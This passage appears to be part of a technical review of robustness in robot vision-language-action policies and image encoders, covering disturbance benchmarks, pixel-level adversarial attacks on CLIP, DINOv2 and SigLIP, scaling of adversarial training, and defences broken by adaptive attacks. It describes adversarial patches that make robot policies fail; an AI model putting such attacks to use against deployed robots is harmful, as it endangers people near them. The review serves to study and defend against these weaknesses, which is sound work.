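The results in the first column are puzzling. JPEG compression at quality 90 is hard to see, yet success was 22.5 points lower with it than without it. Under the mildest setting of each of the 22 disturbances, π0.5 succeeded in 60.5% to 76% of runs, and most other policies show a similar loss. Success fell less with five extra objects than with one.

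A loss this uniform may come partly from the test. Chen and colleagues limited runs to 220 steps, which is short for the ten Long tasks, a quarter of the total. If the limit had cut off the disturbed runs but not the clean ones, it would have caused a loss of about this size. But they say both sets of runs followed the same protocol, and a time limit would not explain the 93% with five extra objects.

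Comparing the three strengths avoids most of this problem. Brightness changes and pixel noise made little difference at any strength. Moving the camera by up to a centimetre and 5 degrees lowered the success rate by about 6 points more than barely visible noise did, while 5 centimetres and 15 degrees lowered it by nearly 40 more. By this measure, π0.5 is fairly stable under small ordinary changes, but its success rate falls steeply as some changes grow.

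Small errors in the robot's movements can do more harm. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) added a constant error of 0.03, about 1.5% of the allowed range, to every part of π0's actions, and its success rate fell from 96% to 23%. With random errors of up to 0.04, the success rate was 63.5%. The linear model of error build-up predicts such a gap between constant and random errors.

### Does broad pretraining help?

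OpenVLA was pretrained on more than 970,000 robot recordings, yet it succeeded in only 1.1% of the *LIBERO-Plus* runs with a changed camera view. OpenVLA-OFT, which starts from the same pretrained model, succeeded in 59.7%, so the breadth of pretraining can't explain the difference. Much of the difference comes from OpenVLA-OFT's wrist camera, since a version without one succeeded in only 16.8%.

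Whether π0 or π0-FAST is more robust depends on which disturbances are tested. The two models share a vision-language backbone and differ mainly in how they produce actions. With a changed camera view, π0 had a success rate of only 15.8% despite having a wrist camera, while π0-FAST reached 66.4%. Fei and colleagues conclude that diverse training made both models more robust, but π0 also had the lowest success rate of the stronger policies when starting from a new pose. In the 17 tests by Guo and colleagues, however, π0 outperformed π0-FAST by 5.1 points on average.

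*Colosseum V2* offers better evidence for pretraining. Morgan and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 and trained ACT on the same 100 undisturbed demonstrations per task. Changes to colours, textures, lighting, the camera and stray objects lowered ACT's score by about 29 points on average and π0.5's by only 8 to 10.

This comparison calls for caution because the image encoder in π0.5 is about 36 times as large as ACT's, so its size may have helped as well as its training. Without disturbances, π0.5 also succeeded in only 21.2% of one-armed and 12.6% of two-armed runs, compared with 29.2% and 44.5% for ACT, so its success rate had less room to fall. Pretraining did not solve the problem of varying object positions, since randomizing them lowered the success of the two-armed π0.5 by 51%, compared with 41% for ACT.

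### Training on the disturbances

Retraining one policy on more varied data is a cleaner test than comparing different policies. Fei and colleagues replayed recorded movements in altered scenes, kept more than 20,000 successful recordings, and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. The camera angles and textures in these recordings differed from those in the tests.

Success over the whole benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The largest gain was under a changed camera view, which the new data had varied, where success rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The new data did not vary the arm's starting pose, and success when that pose changed rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) reports a similar benefit for camera views from adding varied still images, with a gain of 35 points over ordinary imitation after a 60-degree shift in simulation.

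More variety does not always help, though. Guo and colleagues trained π0 on randomly chosen disturbances, much like domain randomisation, and its average success over the 17 tests fell slightly. They then built a method that looks for harmful disturbances. At each training step, it picks the type *i* with the highest value of:

$$r_i + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_i}}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is how much disturbance *i* increases the training loss, *n* is the number of steps so far and *n<sub>i</sub>* is how many times the method has picked *i*. The first term favours harmful disturbances, and the second makes sure the method retries rarely used ones. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. The method also searches for the most harmful pixel changes of up to 8 brightness levels and the most harmful small errors in the demonstrated actions.

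| Training of π0 | Average of 17 tests | Dead pixels | Irrelevant objects | Confusing instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.6% | 20.8% | 93.1% | 79.2% |
| Random disturbances | 61.8% | 54.5% | 80.8% | 56.7% |
| *RobustVLA* without the selection rule | 69.3% | 78.5% | 91.2% | 74.6% |
| *RobustVLA* | 76.6% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 80.2% |

Random training improved results with dead pixels but made the policy worse with stray objects and confusing instructions. Guo and colleagues think the policy overfitted to a few easy disturbances. The selection rule alone accounts for 7.3 points of the full method's gain. Success without disturbances hardly changed (95.5% compared with 96.0%). The gain was much smaller for a 200-newton push on the arm, which training had not included. Success in that test rose from 37.1% to 40.8%.

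Xie and colleagues suspected that a policy learns badly when clean and disturbed examples are mixed, because it learns from the disturbed inputs to ignore details it needs for clean ones. They trained first on disturbances of increasing strength, then only on clean data. The table shows the results for OpenVLA, which succeeded in about 70% of clean runs before this training.

| Training of OpenVLA | Text changes included in training | New text changes | Image changes included in training | New image changes |
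|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 44.9% | 47.0% | 68.6% |
| Clean and disturbed data mixed | 65.6% | 52.7% | 51.1% | 67.4% |
| Disturbed data first, then clean | 68.1% | 55.8% | 51.3% | 68.6% |

Training helped a lot with text and little with images. On the disturbances in the last column, the original policy already did almost as well as on clean images, so training had little to improve. That makes the column weak evidence for Xie and colleagues' conclusion that robustness to image changes does not carry over to new types of disturbance. The column before it is more informative, because the trained policy stayed far below its clean score even on image changes it had trained on.

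### Tests on real robots

Guo and colleagues also compared their method, *RobustVLA*, with π0 on a real arm, with disturbances from a neon light, stray objects, badly calibrated motors, misheard speech and altered images. In one task, π0 trained on 25 demonstrations succeeded in every undisturbed trial but in only 37.5% of disturbed ones. Its success rate under disturbance rose to 60% with 50 demonstrations and 65% with 100. The policy trained with *RobustVLA* reached 92.5% under disturbance with 25 demonstrations, so the kind of data mattered more than the amount.

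Retraining had mixed results in a smaller real-robot test by Xie and colleagues. In one task, adding text before the instruction made the original policy fail all ten trials, while the retrained policy still succeeded in all ten. In another task without disturbances, the retrained policy succeeded in six of ten trials, compared with eight for the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

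Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) tested its own policies in more than 1,600 trials with a two-armed robot, reported in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. The policies had learned from a year of demonstrations on a fleet of such robots. For the best policy, adding an unfamiliar soft toy to the scene reduced performance least, a coloured cloth in the background reduced it more, and asking for an unfamiliar object reduced it most. In videos that a model generated to predict the robot's behaviour, many failures with unfamiliar objects occurred because the robot reached for a familiar object instead. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana.

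The order of difficulty varies between studies. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that stray objects did the most harm on real robots and lighting the least. *LIBERO-Plus* and the literature review in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) both report that camera views and starting positions usually matter more than lighting and backgrounds. The weak effect of lighting is the most consistent finding. The effect of stray objects varies, perhaps because some training scenes are more cluttered than others.

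*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language-action models and three general AI agents at 124 sites, including homes, offices, parks and factories. In 5,699 paired comparisons, two systems tried the same task under the same local conditions, and no system completed open-ended tasks reliably. Even after training on 100 demonstrations per task, no policy completed any of five tasks with a humanoid robot. The ranking of the policies also changed from robot to robot, with an agreement score of 0.24 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). Too many conditions varied between sites to show which disturbance caused a failure, but the results are a reason not to treat a high LIBERO score as a sign of general stability.

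### Average success and the worst case

None of these benchmarks searches for the most harmful small change to a policy's input, so their scores mainly measure average-case robustness. A policy with a higher average score can still do worse in the worst case. Suppose each task has 1,000 possible small disturbances, and one policy fails under 10 of them in every task. Its average success rate is 99%, but an attacker who can find one of those 10 for each task can make it fail every time. A second policy always fails at 30% of the tasks but withstands every disturbance in the rest, so its success rate is 70% both on average and under the worst attack.

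Worst-case success can't be higher than average success over the same set of disturbances, so a low average means the worst case is also low. If the set includes moving the camera by 75 degrees, the *LIBERO-Plus* results show that most of the policies are fragile. They do not show whether these policies would withstand an attacker who can change each pixel by only a few brightness levels.

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 92.4% of runs with new backgrounds, but in only about half of runs with the optimised patch that Liu and colleagues put under the target object.

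Developers can search for ordinary scenes that make a policy fail, an approach between random testing and pixel attacks. The Gemini Robotics Team used AI models to generate scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, such as "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles is unsafe to handle, but no adversarial patterns. They used a video model to predict the robot's behaviour, then reproduced some of the unsafe actions on the real robot.

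## Image models trained on more and broader data

Many driving and robot policies start from an image encoder that other developers trained on a huge collection of photographs. Those photographs are far more varied than the images in any robot dataset. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) notes that OpenVLA uses two such encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. If the variety had made the encoders stable under small perturbations, policies built on them might have inherited some of that stability.

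### What scale has improved

Scale has clearly helped image models handle ordinary, non-adversarial changes to images. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes ViT-22B, an image classifier that Google researchers trained on about four billion images. They then fine-tuned it on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. On ImageNet pictures with added blur, noise, fog and similar damage, it classified 83.7% correctly, compared with 70.1% for a network about 70 times smaller.

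ViT-22B also came closer to human vision in a test of shape bias. The test uses pictures in which the outline suggests one object and the surface texture another, such as a cat filled in with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the outline. It is 96% for people and 20% to 30% for most image networks, but ViT-22B reached 87%, the highest value recorded for a model at the time. This is relevant because one explanation of adversarial examples is that networks rely on fine patterns that people ignore.

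Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered test pictures with coloured geometric masks, random noise, blur and changes of artistic style, then measured the share of correct labels that became wrong. A tenfold increase in training data lowered that share by about 3 percentage points, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by about 13. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so the effect of data alone may be smaller than 3 points.

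The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP models nearly matched it, but their developers had trained them on about 155 times as many images. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2's success partly to careful selection of its training images.

They call their alterations attacks, but they did not search for the most harmful change to each image. Their results, like those for ViT-22B, therefore concern average-case robustness.

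### The same encoders under attack

Results are very different when an attacker has the model's weights and can search for changes that cause errors. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked a version of CLIP that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned pictures. Changing each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels reduced its accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to zero. Its accuracy also fell to zero on five other sets of pictures, including sketches and objects in unusual positions.

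In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) used an even smaller budget of 3 levels. They attacked DINOv2 directly and SigLIP as part of PaliGemma, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. The table gives the lowest result from their three attacks.

| Encoder | Task | Budget | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Label ImageNet photographs | 4 levels | 76.6% | 0% |
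| DINOv2, small | Label photographs of common objects | 3 levels | 94.9% | 0% |
| DINOv2, large | Find photographs of the same landmark (score out of 100) | 3 levels | 88.9 | 0.5 |
| SigLIP in PaliGemma | Answer yes-or-no questions | 3 levels | 95.9% | 71.0% |
| SigLIP in PaliGemma | Answer counting questions | 3 levels | 72.7% | 32.4% |

The large DINOv2 model had the second-lowest failure rate in Zimmerli and colleagues' tests, yet a change to the input that people would hardly notice made it useless for finding landmarks. A larger encoder gave no protection, since the small and medium versions failed just as completely.

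*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) uses DINOv2 to find defects in products. The larger versions of DINOv2 did worse than the small one under attack, even with a defence in place. The paper suggests that their extra layers amplify small changes in the input.

More recent work finds the same result for ordinary encoders. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that LLaVA, a vision-language model built on CLIP, fails almost completely when the budget is 8 levels. Versions with adversarially trained encoders kept part of their performance.

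A model with a high shape bias could still have such failures. The test measures which of two visible cues the model follows, but an attacker can search for a faint pattern that resembles neither.

### Predictive patterns that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial vulnerability to the data. They argue that photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the label, although people don't perceive them. They call these patterns non-robust features because a small change to the image can remove them or replace them with patterns typical of another label. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them.

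For their main evidence, they altered each picture in a training set slightly so that an existing classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored the picture under that label. A picture of a dog with a few faint changes might be labelled "cat", for example. The dataset looks mislabelled to a person, yet a new network trained on it could classify unaltered photographs, so the faint changes must have carried information about real cats. The researchers also built a dataset that kept mainly the robust features, and a network trained on it by standard methods withstood some attacks.

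According to this account, more photographs of the same kind will not remove the weakness. The faint patterns also predict the labels of the new photographs, so a larger dataset may even make the patterns easier to learn. Broader data would help only where it breaks the link between pattern and label. Adversarial training breaks this link by showing the network images in which the faint patterns predict the wrong label.

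This account is probably incomplete. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some perturbations exploit weaknesses specific to one set of weights rather than predictive patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

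### Errors that are always nearby

The other account doesn't rely on hidden patterns. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues studied an artificial task with two classes of points. Each class lies on the surface of a sphere with many dimensions, and the two spheres share a centre. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) explains that the spheres in this dataset have radii of 1.0 and 1.3, so a perfect classifier only has to measure a point's distance from the centre.

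Suppose a classifier mislabels a fraction μ of the inner sphere. Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on how far away those errors can be from a typical point. The errors are farthest away when they all lie together in a single cap, like a slice cut off the side of a ball. With *n* input values, the average distance to the nearest error is then approximately:

$$\bar r \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

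Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. Any other arrangement of the errors brings them closer. This is because in many dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. A cap that covers even 1% of the surface must therefore begin very near the equator, which puts it very near most other points.

The table applies the formula to 150,528 inputs, as in the toy model of a small colour image. For comparison, two random points on the sphere are about 141% of the radius apart.

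| Share of points the classifier gets wrong | Greatest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.60% of the radius |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.96% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1.5% |

Under this account, more data should help by reducing ordinary errors, but very slowly. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles the size of the perturbation an attacker needs. The bound applies unless the classifier makes no errors at all.

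Gilmer and colleagues trained three very different networks on the spheres and found a similar relation between error rate and distance to the nearest error in all three. A network with 29 million parameters behaved much like a far simpler one, so its nearby errors were not evidence of an oddly shaped decision boundary.

Photographs, however, are not spread evenly over a sphere. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, the geometry is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows how to build a nearly perfect robust classifier even for the spheres, although the task becomes extremely difficult for standard networks as the number of dimensions grows.

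Adversarial training also gives reason to doubt that the error rate alone determines the distance to the nearest error. If it did, a less accurate network would be easier to attack, but adversarial training often makes a network slightly less accurate on ordinary photographs and much harder to attack. Ordinary image networks must therefore be more fragile than their error rates require, and non-robust features could explain the difference.

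### Adversarial training at scale

Under both accounts, adversarial training could still work, and Paul Christiano guessed in 2018 that it would, given a large enough model and enough data. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how much scale helps. To save compute, they used small images and a one- or two-step attack for most of the training, then finished with full-size images and a three-step attack. The table shows ImageNet accuracy with a budget of 4 levels.

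| Relative model size | Training images | Relative computing | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.3 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | 1.3 million | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Large | 13 million | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large | 400 million | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge | 1.3 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

The third row isolates the effect of data because the model and the length of training stayed the same. Ten times as many different images raised accuracy under attack by only 1.4 points. The larger gains came from increasing data, model size and training time together. The huge model was barely better than the large one when both trained on 1.3 million images, which suggests that a large model needs more data to be useful. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that for networks with guaranteed robustness, the benefit of more data eventually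 shrinks unless the model grows too.

An even larger model, with a billion parameters, reached 71.0% accuracy under a stronger set of attacks, compared with 59.6% for the previous best network, but used about 12 times as much computing. It was trained only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, yet it also did better than earlier models against attacks that could concentrate their changes on a few pixels. Progress since then has been slower. In 2025, *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reached 71.54% on the same benchmark with the help of generated images.

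The billion-parameter model labelled 83.9% of unaltered photographs correctly. An ordinarily trained network about a third of its size reached 89.6% in the ViT-22B study, so robustness still seems to lower accuracy by about six points. The comparison is rough because the two networks had different training data.

The tradeoff can be much worse for encoders that have to work on all kinds of pictures. CLIP takes a lot of computing to train, and adversarial training often multiplies that by five to ten, so researchers usually fine-tune a finished CLIP model briefly on attacked ImageNet pictures, as TeCoA and FARE do. *Double Visual Defense* instead uses adversarial training from the start, on more than a billion captioned web images, to produce ΔCLIP. The table compares these models on ImageNet and on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because ordinary classifiers mislabel them.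 The budget is again 4 levels.

| Model | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, attack | ImageNet-A, no attack | ImageNet-A, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 77.5% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 19.8% | 3.0% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 23.7% | 2.6% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 46.1% | 21.6% |

The robustness that adversarial fine-tuning adds on ImageNet seems to outweigh the accuracy it loses there, but on the unfamiliar photographs of ImageNet-A, it removed more than two thirds of CLIP's accuracy even without an attack. ΔCLIP kept more of its accuracy across different kinds of images and did better than OpenAI's CLIP on drawings and sketches, but it still lost 31 points on ImageNet-A. It is also a larger network than TeCoA and FARE, so its broader adversarial training may not explain all of its advantage over them.

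Small encoders remain difficult to protect. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tuned a small CLIP model on attacked web images with captions, data that should suit the model better than ImageNet alone. The model's average accuracy over many datasets was 55.8% without an attack and 38.4% under attacks that changed each pixel by one brightness level.

### How far scaling could go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict where adversarial training will level off. They worked with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and a budget of 8 levels. After training many networks on up to 100 million generated images, they fitted a formula for the loss. With perfect training images, it becomes:

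$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but *E* does not. *E* corresponds to an accuracy of about 90% under attack.

Their best network reached 73.7% accuracy under attack and 93.7% without one. They estimated that raising accuracy under attack to human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. This is at least a hundred million times the computing used for their best network. The estimate assumes the methods of 2024, so better algorithms could lower it.

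Part of the remaining error may come from attacks that changed what the picture shows. Three members of the team, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge, examined the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network had misclassified. They concluded that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and that some of these clearly showed a different one. If people would label all the other attacked pictures correctly, their accuracy would be about 90%, the same as the predicted limit. Even without the 727 pictures, the network scored only 79.5%, compared with about 96.5% for people.

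Attacks on robust networks thus sometimes have to change what a person sees. *Double Visual Defense* reports a related effect, in which attacking a vision-language model hardened by adversarial training made text appear in the picture.

Christiano's guess looks partly right. Larger models and more data make adversarial training work better, and the ImageNet results don't show that the gains have stopped. But the gains take a lot of compute, and they depend on choosing in advance how large a perturbation to defend against. Even the best ImageNet model mislabels more than a quarter of photographs when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 4 levels.

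### Defences that failed under stronger attacks

Many proposed defences looked better than adversarial training until researchers tested them with stronger attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also records lower results from attacks designed for a particular defence. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changed by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, the best reliable accuracy under attack rose from 44.0% for the 2018 method of Mądry and colleagues to 73.7% for the network by Bartoldson and colleagues, which still leads the leaderboard.

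Four defences from 2019 and 2020 rank near the bottom, with accuracy of 1.35% or less under AutoAttack. Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 7.4% after a longer search.

Newer defences often add a component to a network that has already had adversarial training. The table compares accuracy with and without the added component. The last row uses CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and comes from a separate RobustBench list.

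| Added component | Original network | Extended, AutoAttack | Extended, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |
| MeanSparse, best network | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MeanSparse, another network | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |

In all four cases, the component seemed to help against the standard attacks, but an adapted or transferred attack lowered accuracy below the original network's. The components had made adversarial perturbations harder to find without making the network more robust.

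Filters that clean the image before it reaches the encoder require no retraining, but how well they work also depends on the attack. When Belousov and colleagues compressed attacked images as JPEGs, DINOv2 labelled 52.7% correctly under projected gradient descent, but only 2.75% under an attack that averages its gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image, much like expectation over transformation.

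Their own defence reduces each colour channel to a few levels, spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, and then blurs the result. With three levels per channel, DINOv2's accuracy was 79.6% under the stronger attack, and 77.3% when the attacker knew about the colour reduction. The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 94.9% to 90.8%.

The 77.3% is probably too optimistic. The adapted attack, as described, imitates the colour reduction but not the blur, which is easy to include in a gradient calculation. One version was also so weak that even the undefended model labelled 91.6% of the pictures correctly, compared with 0.4% under the ordinary attack. Only the defence's designers have tested it so far.

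Breaking defences has become routine enough to be used as a benchmark for AI systems. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether language-model agents can, without help, write attacks that defeat published image defences. Defences that survive today mainly because few experts have tried to break them may soon face many more attempts.

### From the encoder to the policy

A policy built on a fragile encoder may not fail, because the effect depends on how the rest of the system uses the encoder's output. Belousov and colleagues attacked DINOv2 in the landmark task and SigLIP in PaliGemma with the same objective, pushing the encoder's output as far as possible from its normal value. The landmark search, which compares these outputs directly, collapsed. But PaliGemma, which passes them to a language model, still answered 71% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with about half for guessing.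 The two encoders also differ, and an attack aimed at PaliGemma's answers might have done more damage.

Policies vary in the same way. In tests by Bouzidi and colleagues, a large change in image features did not lower DiffusionDrive's driving score. Xu and colleagues found that a patch aimed only at OpenVLA's encoders made the robot fail every time. An attack on a single photograph also doesn't test a policy's other sensors or its ability to correct errors.

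OpenVLA still failed in most runs with an optimised patch after Xu and colleagues had made its encoder more robust, so a more robust encoder does not guarantee a robust policy.
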